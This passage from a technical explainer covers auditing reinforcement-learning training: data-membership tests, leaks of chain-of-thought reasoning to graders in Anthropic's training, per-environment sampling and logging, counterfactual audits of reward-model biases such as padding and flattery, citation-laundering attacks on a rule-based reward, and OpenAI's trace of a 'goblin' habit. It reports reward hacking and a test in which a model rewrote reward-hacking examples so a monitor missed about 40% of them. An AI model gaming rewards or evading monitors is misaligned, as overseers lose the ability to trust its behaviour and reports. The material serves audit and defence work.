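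A positive result would not prove that a provider had broken its promise. If one provider in ten breaks its promise, and the test catches 67% of violators and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, only 43% of the flagged providers are violators. Chen and colleagues also set their threshold using 50 policies they knew to be compliant, and someone testing a single commercial model has no such group. An auditor inside the company who can test the reward model directly would have an easier job, because the reward models had a bias of 0.48 to 0.53 towards the planted style and only 17% to 23% of it reached the policies.

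Membership tests, which need no planted data, look for signs that a particular record was in the training set. For preference data, PREMIA compares the policy with the model from which its training started. It divides the policy's probability of the chosen answer by the starting model's, does the same for the rejected answer, and subtracts the second ratio from the first. If training doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one, the result is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If training changed neither probability, the result is 0.

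When the reward comes from a program check, there is no stored answer to test. In *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed DIBA, a method that works from the prompt alone. It samples several answers to the prompt from the model before and after reinforcement learning. It measures how much the success rate rose and how much the word probabilities changed, and a small classifier combines these measurements.

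On competition mathematics, with Qwen models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, DIBA's AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.84. At a threshold that wrongly flags one in a thousand prompts not used in training, it detected 7% to 15% of those that were. The test therefore gives weak evidence about any single prompt but can give strong evidence about a collection. If a firm owns 1,000 prompts and a developer trained on all of them, a detection rate of 8% would flag about 80, compared with about one if the developer had used none. This comparison assumes that the firm's prompts resemble those used to set the threshold.

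DIBA did little or no better than chance on prompts that the model could already solve before training, because training had little left to change. Easy prompts also caused most of its false alarms, because a model can improve on them by training on other prompts. The full training runs went through the data 60 times, and the traces grew as training continued, so a commercial run with only a few passes would probably leave fainter ones.

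| Method | What it tests | Access needed | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural canary | Whether a provider trains on a class of documents | Ability to upload documents and give feedback; log probabilities | 67% caught at 10% false alarms |
| PREMIA | Whether a preference pair was used | The pair; probabilities from the policy and its starting model | No figure given here |
| DIBA | Whether a prompt with a program check was used | Weights, starting model, the check, labelled examples | 15% caught at 0.1% false alarms |

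### When the grader sees the reasoning

Many models write a chain of thought before they answer. Developers and safety researchers read it for signs that the model is cheating or hiding something. If a grader scores this reasoning along with the answer, reinforcement learning favours reasoning that scores well. A policy that writes "I'll fake the test result" and then fakes it may lose reward for the sentence. It can regain the reward by omitting the sentence and still faking the result. Developers who want the reasoning to stay informative therefore try not to show it to graders.

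In April 2026, Anthropic reported in a risk update on Claude Mythos Preview that this separation had failed. A technical error in a number of training environments gave the reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The environments covered graphical computer use, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. In some cases preference models also received the reasoning. The same error had affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The update also mentions a second exception to the company's rule, in which filters with access to the reasoning had selected some of the supervised training data.

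This was not the first such accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that the system card for Opus 4.6 had already disclosed a separate error, which affected less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed the reasoning of an older model, Claude Opus 4, apparently because it had not decided whether to avoid doing so.

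thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, quotes new estimates of the share of episodes used in training that had exposed reasoning: 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 0.2% for Opus 4.6, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8, and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The figure for Mythos Preview is lower than in April, but the list of affected models is longer. Anthropic also said that it had several times believed almost all the leaks were fixed and then found more. According to Webull, the 2.7% is a lower bound, and new controls are meant to bring the rate below 0.1%.

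Redwood Research speculates that this mistake happened because many groups were building training environments in parallel, any of them could make it, and nobody was responsible for checking them all. It worries most about later, more dangerous models, whose safety assessments will mean little if a developer can't be sure which measurements it trained against. It also notes that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on readable reasoning, and that these incidents may not represent the company's work on safety measures it considers more central.

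### Why the effect is hard to measure

An exposed episode is one in which the reward code had access to the reasoning, but the reasoning may not have affected the reward. A program that extracts a final number and compares it with the solution will give the same score whatever else is in its input, while a preference model's score may depend on every sentence. The 8% figure is therefore a poor measure of how much pressure training put on the reasoning.

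The obvious experiment would be to train the same model again without the error and compare the two, but this would be extremely expensive at this scale. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's essay suggested comparing the three affected areas with unaffected ones, such as software engineering, within one model. This would cost far less, but the areas differ in other ways, and a habit learned in one can spread to the others.

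Redwood Research guesses that the accidents are not the main reason Claude models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's models do. It suspects that Claude models don't sharply separate thinking from answering, so training on their answers also shapes their thinking. A model that starts by imitating an earlier model's reasoning could also learn to leave out the same things.

Each available test covers only part of the question. Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase and found that the model did just as well. This is evidence against a hidden code in the wording, but it doesn't show whether the model leaves things out. In April, the company said it did not know whether the exposure had significantly affected the model's reasoning. By August, in thezvi's paraphrase, it believed the exposure had substantially damaged the ability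 to monitor that reasoning, based on evidence from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task while being watched. The company saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful.

### Reading and altering the grader's input

The most direct check is to save the exact text that reaches the grader and read it. Reading the code that builds the text is less reliable, because templates, truncation and format conversion can all change the text before it reaches the grader. A reviewer should compare the saved text with a written list of what the grader is supposed to see. Anything not on the list is a fault, whether it is the chain of thought, the reference answer or a note from another grader, and so is anything missing, such as the end of a long answer.

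The way training software passes text around makes such faults easy to introduce. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes how reward functions in veRL, a widely used training library, often receive just two strings, the model's output and the correct answer. Anyone who wants the tool calls or the final answer has to extract them from the output. If the output also contains the reasoning, a single mistake in the extraction code is enough to include that reasoning in the text being scored.

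The second check is to alter the part that should be hidden and see whether the score changes. Redwood Research proposes doing this at scale with randomly chosen episodes, changing only the chain of thought and scoring each episode again. If the grader is a deterministic program, any difference proves a leak. A prompted grader may score the same episode differently each time, so the team first has to score the unaltered episode several times. If those scores stay between 0.70 and 0.74 and the altered version gets 0.35, the grader almost certainly received the chain of thought.

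The alteration should be relevant to the grade. Replacing a word with a synonym may leave the score unchanged even when the grader reads everything, whereas inserting "I know this answer is wrong" should lower it. Reading the input shows whether the grader could see the reasoning, and altering the reasoning shows whether it affected the score. A team should fix the leak even if the score doesn't change, because a grader that ignores the reasoning in today's test cases may respond to it after the next prompt edit.

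A program can do part of the reading by searching the grader's input in every episode of the run for several long passages from each chain of thought. It will raise false alarms when the policy repeats its reasoning in the answer, and it will miss leaks where another model summarises the reasoning before it reaches the grader.

Verma recommends testing every reward on handmade examples that are good, bad and nearly right before training starts, because a faulty reward and a model that fails to learn look the same on a training curve. Examples with altered reasoning can easily be included in this test. Before training, Anthropic also checks its environments for exploitable rewards and for prompts that don't match what the reward measures. These checks found many faults but missed some, and the company has not measured how many they catch.

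### How many episodes to read

If a fault affects a share p of all episodes and a reviewer reads n of them at random, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a fraction p of episodes are faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen episodes are all clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives n = log(0.05) / log(1 − p), the number of episodes to check for a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty episode. For small p, this is close to 3 / p.

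| Share of episodes affected | Where the figure comes from | Chance that 100 random episodes include one | Episodes needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Mythos Preview, April estimate | 99.98% | 36 |
| 2.7% | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 93.5% | 110 |
| 0.27% | Opus 4.8 | 24% | 1,109 |
| 0.1% | Target of the new controls | 9.5% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | Upper limit for the first Opus 4.6 error | 1% | 29,956 |

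Redwood Research argues on this basis that reading 100 random grader inputs would probably have caught the larger error, provided the reviewer knew the reasoning wasn't supposed to be there. This knowledge matters because the formula holds only if reviewers recognise the fault every time they see it. If they notice it only half the time, p is halved, and the chance of catching a 2.7% fault with 100 episodes falls from 93.5% to 74%.

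The table also shows that if a team reads 100 episodes and finds no problems, it can be 95% confident only that the rate of problems is below about 3%. To claim a rate below 0.1% with the same confidence, it would have to read about 3,000 episodes and find none.

### Sampling each environment separately

Errors in reward code usually cluster, so randomly sampling from the whole run is inefficient. If the code for one environment passes the reasoning to the grader, the error tends to affect every episode in that environment and none in the others. The April error clustered in this way.

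Suppose a run has a million episodes in 500 environments, and one small environment with 100 episodes leaks in every episode. The leak affects 0.01% of the run, so a random sample needs about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance of finding it. Reading one episode from each environment, 500 in total, is certain to find it. If the environment leaks in only half of its episodes, perhaps because only long answers trigger the fault, reading five episodes from each environment, 2,500 in total, gives a 97% chance (1 − 0.5^5) of finding it.

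This requires a complete list of environments, and the check has to be repeated whenever an environment changes. Errors can also cluster in time. The first Opus 4.6 error was concentrated near the end of training, so a sample from the first week might have missed it. It makes sense to sample each environment again at each stage of training, with extra attention to the last stage, when little training remains to counteract a bad influence.

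Separate sampling helps much less with faults that occur at random across the whole run, such as a server that occasionally mixes up two requests. It also distorts the overall fault rate, because a small environment contributes as many samples as a large one. To estimate what share of the whole run is affected, the auditor has to weight each environment's result by its number of episodes.

### Logging every episode

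Most of these checks depend on a record of what happened in each episode. Verma recommends writing one line per episode to a log file and lists the fields to include. The main ones are these:

| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| Run, training step and sample identifiers | Connect the episode to a version of the policy |
| Full text of the policy's output | Allows new reward code to score it again |
| Tool calls and a digest of the results | Show what the policy actually did |
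| Total reward and each component | Show which part of the reward produced the score |
| Correctness of the answer | Gives a measure separate from the total reward |
| Errors and shortened text | Reveal faults that would otherwise pass silently |
| Reward version and parser version | Show which code produced the score |

For the checks described above, the list also needs a field for the exact input each grader received, because the output text alone doesn't show which parts of it reached the grader.

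Logging each component of the reward matters because the total can hide a decline in one of them. Verma trained a search agent with a reward that added up correctness, use of sources, cost and avoidance of repetition. The share of exactly correct answers fell while the other components improved, but a log of totals would have shown steady progress. Verma's runs used one or a few graphics processors, so his experience is better evidence of which fields are useful than of how hard they are to store for a very large model. When there is too much data to log in full, he suggests logging all evaluation episodes and a sample of the training episodes. That sample should include every environment, or the log will miss the small ones, where a fault can go unnoticed.

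Logs are also useful for answering questions that arise later. In 2026, Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its models by searching stored transcripts. The first search missed a set of transcripts from models that had internet access, and a scan of that set revealed a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including those from reinforcement learning environments.

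No one can read that many, so other models do most of the reading, and they need testing too. Anthropic tested a key part of its training monitor on known examples of reward hacking, and the monitor flagged about 90% of them often enough to count as a severe issue. In one example it missed, the policy stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview rewrite detectable examples to make them harder to spot. A single attempt never pushed an example below the threshold for a severe issue, but with up to ten rounds and access to the monitor's reasoning, the model succeeded with about 40% of them. Anthropic considers the ten-round test unrealistically hard, since it doesn't train the policy against this monitor.

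Finally, somebody should check that the log and the monitors cover everything. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons failed to run on some of Anthropic's traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. The traffic came from a human-feedback vendor and, as thezvi explains, carried a flag that marked it as internal use. A similar flag in a training pipeline could exempt a whole environment from logging. A simple safeguard is to compare the number of episodes the training program used with the number in the log, for each environment, every day.

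## Finding preferences that a reward model was not meant to learn

A reward model trained on clean data and given the correct input text can still reward something nobody wanted, such as padding or flattery. It may have learned any feature that the chosen answers tended to share. An audit of learned preferences looks for features that raise the score without improving the answer.

### Why correlation misleads

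A correlation between a feature and high scores across a few thousand answers doesn't show that the reward model responds to that feature. Suppose answers with bullet points score 0.8 higher on average. Those answers may also be longer and more complete, and the reward model may be responding to those properties instead, so removing the bullet points might not change the scores at all.

Searching the training data for correlations has a similar weakness, because a model doesn't necessarily use every pattern in its data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) showed this with text classifiers, which are simpler than reward models but also learn from labelled text. In one task, classifiers had to decide whether a second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. When the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", the odds of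 the label "contradiction" were ten times as high as otherwise, but neither of the two classifiers tested relied on this pattern. Of ten patterns that passed the statistical tests, one classifier relied on nine and the other on six, although both had the same training data.

To find out whether a feature affects the score, an auditor has to change the feature and score the answer again.

### Running a counterfactual audit

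The auditor first proposes a feature and defines it narrowly enough that two people would agree on whether an answer has it. For example, the auditor could replace "vague", which is too loose, with "makes three or more claims without a number, name or example".

The next step is to create counterfactual pairs, in which two responses differ, as far as possible, only in that feature. A language model usually writes them by adding the feature to an existing answer. But when it pads an answer, for example, it may also correct a spelling mistake or smooth an awkward sentence. If the auditor compares the padded version with the original, they will attribute the effect of these corrections to the padding.

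*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) deals with the side effects of rewriting by rewriting twice. A language model pads the answer, then shortens the padded version. The auditor compares these two rewrites and doesn't use the original. Because both have been through the rewriting model, a change such as a spelling correction will probably appear in both and cancel out. The method works less well if padding and shortening have different side effects.

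The auditor then scores both responses with the same version of the reward model. If the grader compares two responses directly, the auditor should present each pair in both orders, because the order can change the result.

People also judge the same pairs, without knowing which feature is being tested. Their judgments are needed because a feature may be a real improvement. For example, most readers would rather have a recipe as a numbered list than as a paragraph, so a reward model should favour the list.

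Finally, the auditor tests whether the policy acquires the feature. One test that takes little compute is to sample 16 answers to each prompt, keep the one the reward model scores highest, and compare how often the feature appears in the kept answers and in the full set. If 20% of all answers contain flattery but 45% of the kept ones do, training with this reward model will probably increase flattery. A short training run is a better test because training can shift the policy towards answers it would rarely have written at the start.

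### Skew and miscalibration on ten pairs

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, use two measures for such audits. For pair i, let m(i) be 1 if the reward model scores the altered response higher and 0 if it doesn't. Let h(i) be 1 if most of the human raters prefer the altered response and 0 if they don't. With N pairs,

skew rate = (1/N) × sum of m(i)

miscalibration rate = (1/N) × sum of |m(i) − h(i)|.

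The skew rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the altered response. The miscalibration rate is the share in which it disagrees with the human majority. (Elsewhere in statistics, "calibration" usually means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, which is a different property.)

In this invented example, the altered response contains padding:

| Pair | Score, plain | Score, padded | Reward model prefers | Most raters prefer | Disagreement |
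|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | padded | plain | yes |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | padded | padded | no |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.8 | plain | plain | no |
| 4 | −0.6 | 0.1 | padded | plain | yes |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | padded | padded | no |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | plain | padded | yes |
| 7 | 1.1 | 2.0 | padded | plain | yes |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | padded | padded | no |
| 9 | 1.7 | 1.6 | plain | plain | no |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.3 | padded | plain | yes |

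The reward model prefers the padded response in seven of the ten pairs, so its skew rate is 70%. The raters prefer it in four, so theirs is 40%. The two disagree in five pairs, which makes the miscalibration rate 50%.

The right comparison for the 70% skew rate is the human rate, which is 30 points lower, because a high skew rate isn't a fault in itself. The gap can understate the problem because opposite disagreements cancel. A reward model could match the human skew rate exactly and still disagree with people on half the pairs. Here, the reward model favours padding against the raters' judgement in four pairs and does the reverse in one (number 6), so the net difference is three pairs although they disagree on five.

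Neither rate reflects the size of the score gap. Pair 5 counts as much as pair 7, although their gaps are 0.2 and 0.9. The average gap, 0.31 here, is therefore worth reporting too. Ten pairs are far too few for a real audit. Even with 100 pairs, a skew rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points.

### Five features in four reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features, using 100 questions for each: length, list formatting (which they call structure), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, so that a response could agree with it. For vagueness, they used research questions about language technology, where a vague answer is clearly worse.

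GPT-4o wrote the responses, and the researchers rewrote them twice to make the pairs. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers then tested four open reward models, all trained on the same public preference data from Skywork, and three commercial models prompted to act as graders: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The preference models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average. They preferred the list in 89.5% of structure pairs and the longer answer in 60.1% of length pairs. Structure had the largest skew, but skew alone overstates the problem because people preferred lists too. The reward models' miscalibration on structure was about 15%, the lowest of the five features. It was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, so on those pairs the models agreed with the raters about as often as random guessing would.

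In tests of sycophancy, the reward models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did, but they disagreed with people on about 40% of the pairs. The disagreements in each direction roughly cancelled out. The prompted graders were more clearly biased, preferring the flattering answer in about 75% to 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people.

The researchers also looked for the origin of these preferences in 2,500 examples from the Skywork data. When only one of two answers had a list, people chose the one with the list 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. On the rewritten pairs, people slightly disliked these features on average, with a mean correlation of −0.12 between having more of a feature and winning the comparison, while a reward model clearly favoured them, with a mean correlation of +0.36. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that training may turn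 a slight imbalance in the data into a strong preference. If so, an auditor can't dismiss a feature just because its correlation in the training data is weak.

### Training a bias away

The proposed repair is to train the reward model on examples in which the answer with the unwanted feature is rejected. The researchers took preference pairs where neither answer had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, leaving the chosen answer unchanged. They then mixed these pairs with ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena and trained the reward models further.

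Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the reward models' skew and the human skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general accuracy test for reward models, hardly changed.

Broken down by feature, miscalibration fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection, since the original reward models favoured lists no more than people did and flattery somewhat less. With about 100 pairs per feature, increases of four or five points could also be chance. Overcorrection is still plausible because the new examples put each feature only in losing answers, which teaches the reward model to penalise lists, for example, even where people want them.

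A team should therefore apply this repair only to features on which the reward model is more biased than its raters, then repeat the audit for every feature. It should also test with pairs written by a different language model. GPT-4o was involved in both the training examples and the test responses here, so the reward models may have partly learned to recognise GPT-4o's way of being vague.

### Searching for biases that nobody has named

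An audit of five features needs somebody to think of those five. Two recent methods generate the candidates automatically.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. The explainer proposes specific behaviours that might account for the difference. A second language model then adds a proposed behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher one falls. The paper then uses direct preference optimisation on passing and failing explanations to make the explainer favour the kind that pass.

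They tested it on 300 new response pairs for each of three reward models. For one of these models, FsfairX, 48% of the explanations from a small Qwen explainer passed in both directions, up from 32% before the optimisation. The figure was 36% for GPT-4o without special training and 21% for an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. More than half of the best explainer's proposals still failed, so an auditor has to check each one by rewriting and can't rely on how convincing it sounds.

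The method took 50 response pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B and produced a list of six behaviours that might invite reward hacking. He et al. illustrate these behaviours with a question about a model whose accuracy should be about 70% after an update. A plain answer would tell the user to expect about 70%.

| Behaviour | What the altered answer does |
|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | Makes the same point again in other words |
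| Polished prestige style | Replaces "expect" with "anticipate an accuracy level of" |
| Contextual mirroring | Begins by repeating the figures from the user's question |
| Scope broadening | Mentions other measures that the user didn't ask about |
| Assertive decisiveness | Replaces "can expect" with "should expect" |
| Credibility through quantified uncertainty | Adds that it is 80–90% confident in the estimate |

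These are more specific than "length" or "confidence", which makes them easier to test. The last one would be hard to find with a standard checklist because stating uncertainty is normally good, but nothing in this example's question supports the figure of 80–90%. The method doesn't determine which behaviours are biases. Language models did much of that sorting, and a team should have human raters judge the pairs before it adopts the list.

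He and colleagues then used the behaviours for a repair much like the previous one, adding them to rejected answers and training the reward models further. They also trained a control version of each reward model on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table gives accuracy in percent on two tests of resistance to superficial features and on JudgeBench, a test of general judgement:

| Reward model | Version | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
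|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | Original | 70.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| | Ordinary data | 74.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| | Targeted data | 77.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Original | 70.2 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| | Ordinary data | 76.2 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| | Targeted data | 78.7 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
| Skywork V2 | Original | 76.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| | Ordinary data | 77.6 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| | Targeted data | 78.0 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

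Without a control trained on ordinary data alone, a team could easily credit its bias research with an improvement that any additional training would have brought. On RewardHackBench, the targeted data improved RM-Mistral-7B by 8.5 points, but ordinary data alone improved it by 6.0. On JudgeBiasBench, the targeted data had a clearer advantage for the two weaker reward models. Both kinds of data made little difference to the Skywork model, which was the strongest at the start, and its accuracy on the sycophancy part of RewardHackBench fell from 79.5% to 77.1% with the targeted data.

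*UNMASK* starts from the dataset. A language model reads batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a one-line program that returns true or false for any text. The pipeline runs each program on the whole dataset and keeps the patterns associated with a label. Testing hundreds of patterns will turn up some associations by chance, so the pipeline corrects for the number of tests and retests the surviving patterns on data it had set aside.

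Ravuru and Srivastava ran this search on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether a reward model scores a good response above worse ones. In the safety subset, one pattern for apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161, and every item with the pattern had the same label. A reward model could judge those items correctly from the apology alone. Markdown headers predicted the label in the factual accuracy subset, and a teacherly opening predicted it in the mathematics subset. Length had an odds ratio of 2.0 in the ties subset, although that subset was designed to be neutral.

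Ravuru and Srivastava then edited the patterns out of the text classifiers' inputs and checked whether the predictions changed. They didn't do this for RewardBench 2, where they had no reward model to test, so their findings there are only correlations in a benchmark. These correlations can suggest biases to test in a counterfactual audit, but they aren't evidence that any reward model has those biases.

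### Auditing a reward made of rules

Rule-based rewards need auditing too, and they are easier to audit because a program can make exact edits. *HERALD* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examined a reward for policies that search a collection of documents and answer questions with citations. The reward adds up seven terms, including points for a correct answer and well-supported claims, and deductions for each search and for suspicious behaviour.

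The audit takes a logged episode, introduces one violation and recalculates the reward. An attack succeeds if the altered episode scores at least as high as the original. One attack deletes all the searches and keeps the answer. Another cites a document that doesn't exist. A third, called citation laundering, replaces a citation with one to a real document that the policy never retrieved.

A reward for correct answers alone accepted all three attacks (deleted searches, invented documents and laundering). When a penalty for searches was added, deleting them increased the reward, because an episode without searches avoids the penalty. The full reward rejected deleted searches and invented documents on all 593 questions where the audit could test them, so their success rate was below 0.5% with 95% confidence. But laundering succeeded on 6.7% of the questions when the attacker could try up to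 eight replacement documents and keep the one with the highest reward.

The reward already had a check for laundering, but it averaged that check with six other warning flags into a single term, so raising the flag lowered the reward by only 0.55 / 7 = 0.08 points. A separate deduction of 1.2 points reduced successful attacks to zero. A deduction half that size still let 3.2% of attacks succeed.

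Adding penalties can make a reward easier to exploit. A stricter reward with more deductions did worse, with 3.4% of attacks succeeding. In one saved episode, laundering gained 0.81 points under the original reward but lost 0.39 with the new deduction. The stricter reward also took off 0.8 points for citing a document that the benchmark didn't list as evidence. The original episode cited such a document and the laundered version didn't, so laundering gained 0.41 points under the stricter reward.

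As the last step of the audit, Liu, Cui and colleagues also trained two policies whose rewards differed only in the new deduction. The policy trained with the deduction cited more precisely, by about 2 percentage points. It didn't launder citations less often, because neither policy did so more than a handful of times. The deduction applied to only 18 of 58,368 training episodes, and in some of those it had no effect, because the training algorithm subtracts the average reward of several answers to the same question, which cancels any deduction that applies to all of them. With one training run per reward, chance differences between runs could explain the small improvement. The audit shows that the repaired reward ranks the tested violations correctly, but it provides much less evidence about what a policy will learn from that reward.

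### What benchmarks and internal analysis add

Accuracy benchmarks test whole responses, so they can reveal faults that nobody has identified in advance, and rerunning one on every new version takes little compute. But a biased reward model can get the right answer for the wrong reason. If the longer response is the better one in 70% of a benchmark's items, a reward model that always scores the longer response higher will get 70%. *RewardBench 2* describes high accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for good reinforcement learning.

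Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five high-quality reward models, including the state of the art. They found biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence, despite earlier work on all three. They also found biases towards the style of particular language models and biases related to the order of the answers. A reward model therefore still needs an audit even if it does well on benchmarks.

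Interpretability methods examine the list of numbers that a reward model computes for each response before its last layer turns them into a score. A bias sometimes corresponds to a single direction in the space of these numbers. Engineers can estimate that direction from a small set of labelled examples and remove its influence without retraining the model. Fein and colleagues report that such a correction reduced the biases they targeted without lowering the quality of the scores. Other biases were harder to correct this way, presumably because they have no single direction. Other researchers use sparse autoencoders, which break the numbers down into many separate features that people then try to name.

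These methods can show where a reward model represents a preference and sometimes offer an easy way to correct it. They require access to the weights, so they can't be used on graders rented from a supplier. A direction that correlates with length may have no effect on the score, so the auditor still has to change the direction and check whether the score changes.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

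OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the best-documented search for the cause of an unwanted habit in a commercial model. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the team to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

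The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and the company looked at which conversations contained the words. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities at the time, including one called Nerdy, which was instructed to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

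This pointed to the personality but not to a cause. The cause could have been the instructions, which asked for playful language, or the users, since people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk about fantasy games more often. So OpenAI used its coding agent Codex to help compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. Holding the task constant removes differences in what users asked. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to give outputs with the creature words higher scores in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

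The 76.2% figure is a share of datasets, so it doesn't mean that the creature output won 76.2% of the comparisons. A dataset could count as positive whether creature outputs scored much higher or only slightly higher on average. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the figure correctly, while The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* leaves it out.

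The comparison is stronger evidence than a plain correlation but weaker than a counterfactual audit, because two outputs for the same task can differ in many ways. The one with a goblin may also have been funnier throughout. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and scoring the output again would have shown whether the word itself affected the score. OpenAI doesn't report such a test.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the habit had also appeared without them. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions during training under both conditions and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. To illustrate with invented numbers, mentions might have risen from 1% to 3% of responses with the instructions and from 0.02% to 0.06% without them. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably spread from the Nerdy training to responses given without the instructions.

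### Why GPT-5.5 still mentioned goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. Mentions of these words fell in GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the model's supervised data. The earlier policy had been rewarded for creature metaphors and wrote more of them, and some of those outputs probably became training examples for GPT-5.5. Removing the reward did not remove the examples already in the data. The search also found "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" used in the same way, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

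Because GPT-5.5 was already trained, OpenAI added an instruction to its Codex prompt not to talk about goblins, gremlins and several other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. This suppresses the habit only in Codex and does not change the model's weights.

A lineage graph linking each training example to the reward behind it would have flagged GPT-5.5 for checking, whether or not its own training used the Nerdy reward.

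OpenAI's account omits details that an auditor would want. OpenAI doesn't state how many datasets or outputs it compared, how large the score differences were, or what share of the examples in GPT-5.5's supervised data were affected. It also doesn't describe the Nerdy reward, so readers can't tell whether the fault was in a trained reward model or in the instructions for a prompted grader. It reports no controlled experiment, such as training one small model with the affected examples and another without them, so the relative importance of transfer and reused data remains unknown.

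Outsiders can study parts of this on a small scale. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a paper on how habits learned in one context carry over to others, includes a goblin dataset. To make it, the researchers gave a small Qwen model the first line of the Nerdy instructions and told it to always include a goblin. The model then answered prompts from a sample of 10,000, and the researchers kept only the answers that included a goblin.

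A standard bias audit probably would not have caught the problem early, because nobody had listed goblins as a feature to check, but a simple word count might have. At regular points in training, a program can list, for each reward, the words whose frequency has grown fastest since the start. An auditor can then test the strangest of these words with counterfactual pairs.

### What an audit can miss

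Rewrites rarely change only one feature. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example for length, the short answer is that exercise helps the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version adds jogging, a target of 30 minutes a day and a drop in cortisol. It has more jargon and information as well as more words, and a reward model that preferred it might be responding to any of these. Rewriting twice removes side effects that both versions share, but not changes that always accompany the feature. An auditor can reduce the problem by reading a sample of pairs and discarding those with a second obvious difference.

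Human raters share some of the biases that the audit is meant to find. In the sycophancy pairs, people chose the flattering answer about half the time, and a reward model that copied all of their choices would have a miscalibration rate of zero. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, comparing several raters can separate the real reasons for people's preferences from irrelevant ones. One assumption is that no irrelevant factor influences every rater. If all the raters slightly prefer confident answers, the auditor can't tell from their choices whether they are responding to confidence or quality. Adding raters with the same bias won't help, so the auditor needs outside evidence, such as questions with known answers or experts who check the facts.

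An audit that finds no problems also covers only the features, prompts and languages that the auditor tried. The tests in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used single questions in English, and flattery may work differently over a long conversation. Automatic discovery covers more features, but not all of them. *UNMASK* tried 95 patterns on the part of RewardBench 2 about following precise instructions, and none passed the statistical tests. Either that part contains no surface shortcut, or it contains one that a one-line program can't express.

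## Testing whether a reward model can be replaced or reused

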